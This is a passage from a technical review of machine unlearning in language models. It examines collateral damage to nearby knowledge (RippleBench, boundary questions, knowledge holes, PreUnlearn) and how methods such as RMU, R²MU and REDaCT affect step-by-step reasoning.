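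Rinberg and colleagues offer two explanations for the step. Unlearning may suppress particular forms of words but leave the concept intact. Some "neighbors" may also be unrelated articles that share a word. For example, *Agent Orange* is the name of both a herbicide and a punk band.

A simpler explanation is that the two sets of questions test different things. Experts wrote WMDP to cover specialist knowledge close to weapons work, whereas RippleBench covers the main facts in encyclopedia articles. Removing the first kind of knowledge and keeping the second is roughly what the developers wanted. The original RMU used Wikipedia as its retain text. If the Llama3 version did the same, its training directly protected the kind of text that RippleBench draws on.

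The position of the correct answers may also distort the gap. In RippleBench the correct option is C 44% of the time and A only 10%, so a model that always picks C would score 44%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't matter when comparing a model before and after unlearning, because both versions see the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter the model tends to pick when it is uncertain.

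Rinberg and colleagues' crowd workers answered questions about equally well at every distance, and the researchers argue that this rules out a flaw in the benchmark. The result suggests that the questions don't get worse as distance grows, but the gap is between RippleBench and WMDP, which the workers never compared.

Unlearning lowers accuracy much more on questions that resemble WMDP more closely. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe biology questions, which they call boundary questions, in 25 areas that WMDP covers, matching its technical depth and style. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, with the loss in above-chance accuracy in parentheses.

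| Model and method | Boundary questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 100 → 26 (99%) | 60.1 → 40.2 (57%) |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 100 → 48 (69%) | 60.1 → 53.9 (18%) |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 98 → 47 (70%) | 58.7 → 57.6 (3%) |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 98 → 28 (96%) | 58.7 → 52.8 (18%) |

The most informative case is RMU on Zephyr-7B, because the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge but lost 70% of its above-chance score on safe questions about topics close to the removed one. RMU damaged Llama-3-8B so much overall that its score on these questions is weak evidence of specific damage to nearby topics. No biologist checked the questions, although a human expert approved a matching set on cybersecurity. Still, the drops are too large to be explained by a small sample.

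RippleBench and the boundary questions probably give different results because their questions are close to the target in different ways. An encyclopedia question about anthrax shares the forget set's subject, while a boundary question also shares its vocabulary and level of detail. RMU and ELM both train on research papers, so they could easily affect anything that reads like a research paper about microbes, dangerous or not.

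### Does the curve belong to the method or the model?

Rinberg and colleagues also ran ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and the ripple curves were nearly identical to the one for Llama3. They suggest that the curve is a property of the unlearning method rather than the model. If so, the curve would tell us little about how models organize knowledge.

The four matching curves are weaker evidence than they appear. ELM was the only method tested on all four models, and RMU was tested on just Llama3 and Zephyr-7B. Zephyr-7B is a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, so the four models count as only three independent ones. Each point on a curve averages over more than 2,600 questions, so two models could lose quite different facts and still produce the same curve.

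One would also expect the curves to match if the models organize knowledge alike. All of them learned from large collections of internet text, in which articles about anthrax presumably mention the same bacteria, drugs and attacks. Models trained on similar text could well relate topics in similar ways, in which case removing the same topic would do similar damage in each.

A third possibility is that the curve mostly reflects how much a model has forgotten. Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM left five models with scores between about 30% and 34% on WMDP biology. Diamant and colleagues found that RMU damaged boundary knowledge more than ELM did on Llama-3-8B but less on Zephyr-7B, which is hard to explain if each method has its own fixed curve. On both models, the more damaging method had also lowered the WMDP score further.

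Diamant and colleagues found the same pattern with three further methods. On Zephyr-7B, ranking all five methods by remaining WMDP accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by boundary accuracy. On Llama-3-8B, the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. Because methods as different as RMU and ELM show the same trade-off, it is more plausible that hazardous and boundary knowledge are entangled. However, the same pattern could also appear if the retain set didn't protect boundary knowledge under any of the methods.

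The retain set matters for subjects further from the removed topic. When Gandikota and colleagues ran ELM on Zephyr-7B without its retain loss, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, which is no better than guessing. That model's accuracy would presumably stay low at any distance from the removed topic. The recovery with distance is therefore partly a result of the training, and can't by itself show that distant subjects are separate in the model.

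A damage curve for RMU also depends on how a team tuned the method, even when the model is the same. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model scored 46% on WMDP biology and lost seven points on MMLU. When LLM GAT applied it to the same model, the score was 26% and the MMLU loss was five points.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the model's organization, researchers would need to hold the method, the forget set and the degree of forgetting fixed while changing how the models learned the subject. They could train two models from scratch on the same facts, one on documents that mix hazardous and ordinary virology and the other on documents that keep them separate. They would then run ELM on both until the hazardous scores matched. If the damage curves still coincided, that would support the idea that the method determines their shape. If the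 first model lost more of its ordinary virology, then the way models organize knowledge must contribute.

*Behemoth* proposes fully synthetic training data for studies of this kind, based on the same idea that the effect of editing a model depends on the data it learned from. *PreUnlearn* (2026) does the complementary experiment, keeping the model and method fixed and varying the text to be removed.

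Researchers could run an easier first test on existing models by comparing losses topic by topic instead of comparing average curves. The method is the more likely cause if the damaged topics change with it, but if different methods damage the same topics in one model, the cause is more likely the model's organization (or the shared retain text).

### Searching for the holes

RippleBench fixes its questions in advance, so it can miss damage to knowledge those questions don't cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for such damage directly. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

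The researchers looked for holes in the unlearned model's knowledge in two ways. To test what they call adjacent knowledge, they had a language model pick keywords from the forget texts and write harmless questions about them. For example, a text about building a bomb might lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. To test latent knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. They rewarded this second model for each valid question that drew a poor answer, with the highest reward when the answer was gibberish, and gave it extra reward for varied questions. A third model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

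Ko and colleagues tested the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had made with RMU. On 105 adjacent questions, the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers got the lowest grade, compared with none before unlearning. On 75 latent questions, the average fell from 7.7 to 1.0, and 98.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. But the model's MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely fell, as in the original study.

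Ko and colleagues chose the 75 questions behind the 98.7% failure rate because the unlearned model had responded to them with gibberish, so a rate near 100% was built in. The figure doesn't measure the share of the model's knowledge that unlearning destroyed or the share of losses that standard benchmarks miss, which the study doesn't estimate. The 46% figure for the adjacent questions is more useful because the researchers wrote those questions without reference to the model's failures. It applies only to questions built from words in the forget texts, and nobody knows how often ordinary users would ask one.

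Even so, it undermines the claim that RMU leaves general ability untouched. MMLU requires only a letter as an answer, and a model can often pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. When Ko and colleagues asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, or how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment, the model replied with disconnected fragments of words. Such answers are a failure of language as much as of knowledge, and the facts may still be in the weights. The benchmarks support the narrower claim that the model still does well on multiple-choice questions about most other subjects.

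The damage from RMU was also fairly close to the removed topic. The search was not limited to any subject, and some of its starting questions came from general Wikipedia text, but the 75 questions it ended with were nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related medicine. This fits the earlier finding that RMU mostly leaves knowledge of subjects far from its target intact.

Three methods that work on the model's predictions instead of its activations did more widespread damage. Ko and colleagues used them to remove 50 harmful exchanges, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The damage extended to cooking, history and mythology. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one of the models repeated the word "here" until it reached its length limit. The RMU test used a different model and forget set, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference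 in damage.

Chance also affected the size of the damage. Ko and colleagues ran one of the three methods, LLMU, with several random seeds, this time updating all the model's weights. The average grade on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 across the runs. Because the model, method and texts were the same in every run, the structure of the original model can't explain that much variation.

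Ko and colleagues then tried to fix these failures by adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade went from 39% to 8%, then up to 65% and down to 28%. After every round, a new search found more failures. If the model failed adjacent questions only because it stored that knowledge together with the harmful material, changing the retain set should not have made that much difference.

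## Predicting which knowledge is damaged, from one hundred removals

Ko and colleagues could search for knowledge holes only after unlearning had made them. If the damage reflects how a model organizes what it knows, researchers should be able to predict it beforehand. *PreUnlearn* tests this idea on one hundred different forget sets, whereas every ripple curve in RippleBench came from removing the same hazardous biology. The *PreUnlearn* researchers found that every method they tried did more damage on texts closer to the removed ones, and that they could predict much of the pattern from the texts alone. It is less clear whether the pattern concerns knowledge or wording.

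### Ten domains, two models and three methods

The texts come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both models had low perplexity on it from the start, so they had probably already learned from these articles. The researchers split the articles into passages and used a small separate language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm grouped the passages into ten domains. From each domain, the researchers drew ten forget sets of 50 passages and set aside others for testing.

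They then removed each forget set from fresh copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately using gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions. This produced 600 unlearned models. They divided each model's perplexity on a set of passages by the original model's perplexity on the same passages, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

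The one hundred forget sets amount to fewer than one hundred independent trials because some of them share passages. The ten sets in each domain need 500 passages in total, but the median domain has only 346, so sets must overlap in at least half of the domains. For questions about how damage depends on subject, the sample size is closer to ten, the number of domains.

### Damage at three distances

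The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy figures come from a multiple-choice quiz that the researchers built from the passages and ran only on this combination of model and method.

| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 |

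The average perplexity ratios had the same order for both models and all three methods, but their size varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set nearly thirteenfold, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65 in either model. The material seems to determine the order of the ratios, while the algorithm determines their size.

Some of the difference in size is because the models forgot different amounts. The researchers used the same default training settings throughout and did not adjust the methods to produce equal forgetting. A model whose perplexity on the forget set has risen by 5% has hardly forgotten it, so it's unsurprising that other passages were barely affected.

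Gradient ascent had no retain loss here, so nothing in the training protected any other text. Damage to distant domains is therefore weak evidence of entanglement, because unprotected gradient ascent tends to damage a model generally. But the lack of protection makes the order of damage more informative. In the experiments on hazardous biology, distant subjects may have survived because the retain set covered them better than it covered virology. Unequal protection can't explain the gradient ascent results in *PreUnlearn*, where every domain was equally unprotected and damage was still greatest in the passages nearest the target.

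The quiz results show a weaker effect than the perplexities. If the questions had four options, the model lost about 26% of its above-chance accuracy on the forget set, 11% on the same domain and 9% on other domains. It therefore kept roughly three quarters of the knowledge it was meant to lose, even though its perplexity on those passages had risen fivefold. The gap between the same domain and other domains was only 0.7 points. The quiz therefore supports the claim that the target knowledge was damaged most, but it is weak evidence on whether knowledge in the same domain is more at risk than knowledge elsewhere.

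*PreUnlearn* also reports that the most damaging forget set caused 2.15 times as much damage as the least damaging one. That figure matches 5.20 divided by 2.42, which the paper gives elsewhere as the gap between the forget set and other domains, so it may be a mistake. A comparison of every pair of domains is better evidence that the choice of text to remove affects the damage. Removing some domains caused wider damage than removing others, and some domains were more easily damaged whatever was removed.

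### The collateral damage ratio

To compare removals of different strength, the researchers divide the damage to an evaluation set $e$ by the damage to the forget set $f$, measuring each as the logarithm of its perplexity ratio $R$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log R_e}{\log R_f}$$

Suppose unlearning raises perplexity from 10 to 40 on the forget set and from 10 to 20 on some other passages. The collateral damage ratio $\rho$ is then $\log 2/\log 4$, or 0.5, so the other passages took half as much damage as the forget set. A ratio near 0 means the removal was selective, a ratio of 1 means it damaged both sets equally, and a ratio above 1 means it damaged the other passages more than the forget set.

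Applied to the averages for gradient ascent on Llama, the formula gives about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for other domains. This is a very poor selective lesion, because passages on unrelated subjects took more than half as much damage as the target.

The logarithms make the ratio easier to interpret. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so $\rho$ is the rise in loss on the evaluation set divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. For one small step of gradient ascent, both rises follow from the same approximation as before:

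$$\rho_{f,e} \approx \frac{\nabla L_e\cdot\nabla L_f}{\lVert\nabla L_f\rVert^2}$$

The step size cancels out, so the ratio measures how far the two sets of texts depend on the weights in the same way, which is close to what entanglement means. But the approximation fails for large changes, such as a fivefold rise in perplexity. The ratio is also unreliable when the model has forgotten almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

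### How well the texts predict the damage

The researchers next trained statistical models to predict $\rho$ before any unlearning. The inputs were 80 measurements of the forget set, the evaluation set and the relation between them, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. None of the measurements used gradients or an unlearned model.

The researchers tested the predictors in two ways on forget sets from domains the predictors had not been trained on. For nine of the domains, they left out one at a time, trained on the other eight, and tested on the one left out. They kept the tenth domain for a final test. The table gives the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions explained ($R^2$). The researchers tried three types of predictor, and each row reports the type that did best on the nine domains, because choosing it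 after seeing the final test would inflate the result.

| Model and method | Nine domains, each left out in turn | Tenth domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Explaining at least half of the variation in a new domain is a good result for a method that uses so little information about the model. This result may overstate how well the predictions would carry over to entirely new material. The tests leave out a domain's forget sets, but the evaluation passages come from a common pool, so a predictor could have learned which passages are fragile under any removal.

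The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, with less damage when the sets were farther apart. On Llama, using all 80 measurements instead of only the average embeddings raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but left it at about 0.6 for UNDIAL. However, another passage of the paper gives a best rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent in what is supposed to be the same test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact strength of the predictions is uncertain.

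The other measurements are harder to interpret. In *PreUnlearn*, forget sets whose passages resembled one another tended to do more damage. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) had found that forget sets with more varied internal representations did more damage. The two papers measured variety differently, *PreUnlearn* in text embeddings and *UPCORE* inside the model being unlearned. Also, with 80 overlapping measurements in one regression, the weight on any one of them may not mean much.

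### Why damage would follow similarity

Damage near the target can arise even in a system with no stores of knowledge at all. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. Gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$ can only move the weights along the direction of $x_f$. If it moves them by $\kappa x_f$, the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ changes by $\kappa\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$, where the angle brackets measure how much the two examples overlap. The measure of damage is squared error, so it grows as the square of that overlap:

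$$\text{excess loss on } x_q \approx c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

The factor $c$ depends on the deleted example, the noise in the data and the number and size of the steps, but not on $x_q$. A retained example with an overlap of 0.9 is therefore damaged nine times as much as one with an overlap of 0.3. This is a simple version of the pattern in *PreUnlearn*, where geometry determines which examples are damaged more and the unlearning procedure sets the overall amount of damage.

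Dolgova and Stich measure damage against a model retrained without the deleted examples, not against the original model. This excludes losses that come from never having seen those examples, so any remaining damage comes from the unlearning method. They trace this damage to the targets used in unlearning. Random labels, for instance, push the model toward wrong answers on the deleted examples, whereas a retrained model would make sensible guesses based on similar ones. The error then spreads to whatever overlaps with the deleted examples.

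Training on retained data during unlearning helps only to a limited extent. In an analysis of a simple classifier, it can restore the right predictions on the retained examples, but the model can still misclassify new examples that overlap with the deleted ones. Using better labels for the deleted images did help. These labels came from a small network trained on the images' retained neighbors. On a standard image-recognition dataset, this method brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one, especially near the deleted examples.

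These results come from linear models and image classifiers, so they show only what could be happening in a language model. But *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same proximity effect in language models. After unlearning, answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations.

If the same mechanism operates in *PreUnlearn*, removing one body of knowledge need not damage another that overlaps with it in the model. The overlap determines where errors spread, but a method that introduced fewer errors would spread fewer. Gradient ascent is close to the worst case. Fifty particular Wikipedia passages would presumably be only a little harder to predict for a model that had not been trained on them, and certainly not five times harder.

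### When the damage follows the question's form

Texts on the same subject also tend to share wording, so similarity between embeddings can't show whether damage depends on shared knowledge or shared wording. In 2025, researchers separated the two by making Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn facts about ten famous people and testing it on three kinds of neighboring question.

If the target is J.K. Rowling, there are three kinds of neighbor. The first is a question about someone closely linked to her, such as the actor Daniel Radcliffe. The second is a question about someone in the same profession, such as the novelist Ian McEwan. The third has the same form as a question in the forget set, such as "When was X born?", but is about someone or something else. To find this third kind, the researchers masked names and dates and counted the character edits needed to turn one question into another. They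 treated two questions as similar in form if they scored at least 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The other two kinds of neighbor scored 0.4 or less.

They tuned four unlearning methods to reach roughly equal forgetting, a control that *PreUnlearn* lacks. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to reply "I don't know", and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer such replies to the original answers. The table shows how much of its combined score for answer quality the model lost.

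| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Performance fell most on questions of the same form as the forget set under every method, but the extra loss was modest compared with the loss that all the neighbors shared. Because the experiment has no questions that differ from the forget set in both subject and form, we can't tell how much of the shared 42 or 43% loss under gradient ascent comes from closeness of subject and how much from general harm to the model.

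The researchers conclude that syntax drives the damage. I would claim only that, at least for facts about people, syntactic form matters as well as subject matter, and that we can confuse the two if our tests ignore form.

 

Rewording the test questions did not close the gap. Under gradient ascent, the model lost 56% of its score on reworded versions of the same-form questions and 49% on reworded versions of the others, so the exact wording does not explain the gap. Questions that share a form usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a birth date or an award, and the damage may spread to the same kind of fact about other people.

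The result also did not appear in the detailed scores from the group's other test, which removed invented authors from a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained on facts about them, although the paper describes the same pattern there. Under gradient ascent, scores fell 35% on same-form questions and 42% on questions about other invented authors. Questions about other authors also lost more under DPO and "I don't know" training, and the two groups were level under NPO. Each group had only 34 questions, so it is uncertain which kind is damaged more.

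Form does seem to matter for protection. Using same-form questions as the retain set preserved more performance on such questions than using the other retain sets, by an average of 14.7 or 7.35 percentage points depending on the retain loss. Performance on the other neighbors was often as good or better. The unlearning method in *GONE* (2026) protects the facts closest to the target, but replacing 80% of those neighbors with random, distant entities barely changed the score for preserving other facts, from 0.882 to 0.894. That would make sense if a retain set works partly by showing the model the right kind of question, whatever its subject.

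One possible mechanism is that unlearning suppresses the stock phrasing of an answer more than the name or date inside it, which would also damage any other answer with the same phrasing. This explanation comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which also found that syntax affects how easily forgotten answers return. The same mechanism may also help explain the heavy losses on Diamant and colleagues' boundary questions, which imitated the style of WMDP.

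### Finding the damage inside the model

Text similarity is an indirect guide to what happens in the network. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a tool that compares a model's internal features before and after unlearning to infer which subjects were damaged. The paper describes this as predicting side effects, but the tool needs the unlearned model, so it detects damage that has already happened, without testing the model on each subject.

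A single activation in a language model usually plays a part in representing many unrelated concepts. To untangle them, Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features. It takes the activations $a^{(b)}$ of the original model and $a^{(u)}$ of the unlearned one on the same text, and keeps only the strongest features:

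$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\Psi([a^{(b)};a^{(u)}])\big), \qquad \hat a^{(b)} = zD^{(b)}, \qquad \hat a^{(u)} = zD^{(u)}$$

Here $\Psi$ is the encoder, and the matrices $D^{(b)}$ and $D^{(u)}$ rebuild each model's activations from the shared features $z$. Every feature has one row in each matrix. If its row is much shorter in $D^{(u)}$ than in $D^{(b)}$, the unlearned model uses the feature less, so unlearning has probably weakened it.

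The crosscoder learned roughly 100,000 features of the models' 14th layer from 200 million tokens of general text, without access to the forget set. Another language model read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common, and assigned each description to a subject. Kassem and colleagues then compared these subjects with the MMLU subjects in which scores had fallen.

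MNEME was tested on three models after RMU had lowered their WMDP scores to about 30%. Its accuracy was 96% on a Llama model with three billion parameters, 98% on Zephyr-7B and 92% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 47% for random guessing. It also did much better than GPT-4o, which had to guess from general knowledge which subjects were related to the removed material. If that comparison is fair, common sense about which subjects belong together is a poor guide to what RMU damages.

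The accuracy figures may be easier to achieve than they look. In another experiment in the same paper, random guessing has a precision of 100%, meaning no false alarms, and an accuracy equal to the share of affected subjects it caught. Both can be true only if every subject tested was affected. If Kassem and colleagues scored the unlearning experiment the same way, a tool that flagged every subject would have scored 100%. They report no false-alarm rate for the unlearning experiment, so it's unclear how well MNEME distinguishes damaged subjects from intact ones.

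They suggest that the lower score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reflects greater entanglement in larger models. Three models are too few to support this, and Zephyr-7B, which is more than twice the size of the smallest model, had the highest score. MNEME's evidence is also correlational, as they acknowledge. For example, a weakened chemistry feature shows that RMU changed how the model represents chemistry, but not that chemistry and hazardous biology depended on the same parts of the model beforehand. Testing that would require changing how entangled the two subjects are before removing one of them.

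## What unlearning does to step-by-step reasoning

The losses described so far are mostly of knowledge, such as introductory virology or facts about other novelists. With reasoning models, researchers can also test for more general losses. These models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers can check whether a model that has lost a subject still solves hard problems in other subjects, and they can read its trace for signs of the removed knowledge.

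The results suggest that a model can stop answering questions on hazardous biology and still be able to do mathematics. Some unlearning methods destroy mathematical ability too, but the cause seems to be the method rather than the loss of biology knowledge. The effect on reasoning about the removed subject is much less clear.

### Two reasoning models without hazardous biology

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used two models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made them by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model. Wang and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge with RMU, using Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and then ran three difficult benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and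 GPQA Diamond has graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

RMU lowered the larger model's score from 53% to 33% on AIME, from 94% to 73% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 41% on GPQA. NPO lowered all three scores to zero.

The zero on GPQA means that the model was not giving usable answers at all, because a model that had only forgotten all its science would still get about 25% by guessing. Its scores after NPO are therefore very weak evidence of what it knew or how well it could reason.

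RMU did less damage, and the damage didn't increase with the amount of knowledge lost. The smaller model lost 25% of its above-chance score on MMLU, compared with 11% for the larger one, yet the smaller model's MATH-500 score hardly changed (86.0% before and 86.4% after). If mathematics depended on the knowledge that RMU disrupts, we would expect that score to fall too.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran RMU with a different forget set, about a thousand safety-related prompts with reasoning traces. The larger model then scored 33% on AIME, 72% on MATH-500 and 35% on GPQA. The damage to mathematics was almost identical with both forget sets, as one would expect if the method caused it.

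Because GPQA includes biology, the lower score after removing hazardous biology could reflect lost knowledge, worse reasoning or both. But the score fell further when the forget set was not specifically about biology, so lost biology knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the drop.

### Removing the traces as well as the answers

RMU also left some of the hazardous knowledge in the traces. When asked about the role of an element in viral RNA, the smaller model wrote that option C was correct and explained why, but then gave A as its final answer. Wang and colleagues used another language model, o3-mini, to check the traces for WMDP questions. A trace counted as leaking if it supplied relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. After RMU, 20% of the smaller model's traces and 31% of the larger model's still leaked.

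Forcing the model to begin with an empty trace barely helped, because the model often reasoned after it anyway. Penalizing words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a change of direction in a trace, didn't help much either.

Wang and colleagues therefore extended RMU to the traces, in a method called R²MU. They split each forget text into segments and prompted the model to reason about each one. A new loss, $L_{\text{unthink}}$, applies RMU's forget loss to the resulting traces, which scrambles the model's activations on them. A second loss, $L_{\text{reasoning}}$, protects reasoning and has the same form as RMU's retain loss, but uses worked mathematics solutions written by R1.

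Training minimizes $L_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha L_{\text{unthink}} + \beta L_{\text{reasoning}}$, where $L_{\text{RMU}}$ is the original method's full loss, including its retain loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added losses. The table gives the results as percentages. Lower is better for WMDP and leaking traces.

| Model and method | WMDP | Leaking traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
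|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B, R²MU without mathematics loss | 32.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| 14B, original | 75.7 | 86.5 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU without mathematics loss | 31.0 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
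| 14B, R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

With the full method, both models did little better than guessing on WMDP and kept nearly all of their mathematical ability. The larger model's drop on AIME was equal to one problem out of 30. Without the mathematics loss term, the WMDP and MMLU scores barely changed, but the smaller model failed every problem on the other three benchmarks.

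That collapse probably happened because traces about viruses resemble traces about algebra. In both, the model restates the question, tries an approach, writes "wait" and goes back. A loss that scrambles the first kind can easily scramble the second, and Wikipedia articles contain nothing similar that would protect it. MMLU scores didn't show the collapse, presumably because a model can choose a letter without a long trace. In the smaller model, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the MATH-500 score from 40% to 84%, so the damage depended heavily on the weight given to the protection.

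*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides another sign that mathematics scores can change for reasons unrelated to the forgotten subject. It reports that an RMU-style method could improve Qwen2.5-7B's mathematical reasoning by using a direction learned from worked examples, although larger gains usually came with worse results on the unlearning tests.

### What the collapse looks like

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested how an R²MU model behaves when someone asks about the removed subject, which the mathematics scores don't measure. The experiment started from a version of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had learned biographies of invented authors, and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. R²MU left no leaks in the final answers, but on 95 to 100% of the questions about removed authors, the model's reasoning collapsed into loops of fragments or punctuation. Often the trace never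 ended, so the model gave no answer. One trace consisted of more than 1,500 "sentences" of full stops and commas.

Wang and colleagues give similar examples from their biology experiment. On the question about viral RNA, the R²MU model wrote a string of phrases such as "wait, no" and then chose a wrong option. This counts as successful forgetting under their measure, because a repetitive or irrelevant trace leaks nothing. A model that can't write a sentence about the subject could therefore also get the near-zero leak rates in the table.

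An existing benchmark for this kind of unlearning even rewards collapse. Two parts of its score give credit for traces that differ from the original reasoning, and a row of punctuation differs from it almost completely. Maccoby and Wang found that, on the largest forget set, R²MU's collapsed traces scored higher on those two parts than coherent refusals did for 96% of the questions.

R²MU also damaged knowledge it was supposed to spare. Maccoby and Wang scored utility from 0 to 1 by combining several measures of answer quality on other invented authors, real authors and general facts. The score fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. They used the settings that had worked best for Wang and colleagues, which may not suit facts about invented authors, so better tuning might have reduced the loss.

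Their alternative, REDaCT, works while the model is answering. A small classifier reads each sentence of the trace and flags the first one that reveals something about a removed author. The system cuts the trace there, inserts a short sequence of learned vectors and lets the model continue. Maccoby and Wang trained these vectors to make an "I don't know" answer likely and the original continuation unlikely. They also added a training term meant to keep the text coherent.

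On the largest forget set, with 400 questions, REDaCT produced a coherent refusal every time, and utility was almost unchanged at 0.786. On a second model with seven billion parameters, REDaCT refused 99.3% of the time, and utility fell from 0.652 to 0.618. R²MU collapsed on 91% of its non-leaking answers on that model, and utility fell to 0.381. On indirect questions, which each drew on about three removed facts, REDaCT leaked nothing in the answers and gave coherent refusals at least 93% of the time.

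Like the prompt classifier that Liu and colleagues tested, REDaCT never changes the model's weights, so these results are weak evidence about separable abilities. The classifier flagged no questions about the other invented authors, so the model answered them as it had before. Maccoby and Wang describe REDaCT as preserving reasoning, but they tested no mathematics or other multi-step problems. They showed that the model stays coherent, usually by stopping early and saying it doesn't know.

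### Steering around the directions used for reasoning

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to protect reasoning with R-MUSE, a method that also leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the model runs. They worked with models that take both images and text and had learned profiles of invented people.

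It first finds a direction in the activations that separates refusing to answer from recalling a removed fact. To find what needs protection, the researchers had the model answer other questions twice, once step by step and once with a direct answer. The main differences between the two sets of activations define what they call the reasoning retain subspace. The system then subtracts from the refusal direction whatever lies in this subspace, and steers the activations along the remainder. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace and $v$ is the original direction, the remainder is

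$$(I-P)\,v$$

A gate also makes the system do nothing when a question's activations already lie mostly within the subspace, on the assumption that such a question is unrelated to the removed people.

Removing 5% of the profiles from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B lowered multiple-choice accuracy on those profiles from 60.7% to 32.5%. Accuracy stayed at 54% on the retained profiles and 60% on real celebrities. Without the protected subspace, accuracy on the removed profiles was similar, at 36.0%, but it fell to 34.0% on the retained profiles and 37.0% on celebrities. Li, Yao and colleagues also report a noticeable drop in the share of reasoning traces that another model judged valid and supported by the evidence.

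Removing the subspace also removed the gate, so the system steered on every question, including those about people it was supposed to remember. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the missing gate and how much from steering through the unprotected directions. It therefore doesn't prove that reasoning has its own directions in the network and that steering through them destroys it. A version that keeps the gate and drops only the subtraction would separate the two effects.

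The mathematics in the paper gives some reason to suspect that the gate matters a lot. R-MUSE rotates the activations toward the steering direction and keeps their length the same, so the part that lies in the protected subspace has to shrink. If the full angle to the steering direction is $\theta$ and the system rotates by a fraction $\lambda$ of it, the protected part is multiplied by

$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

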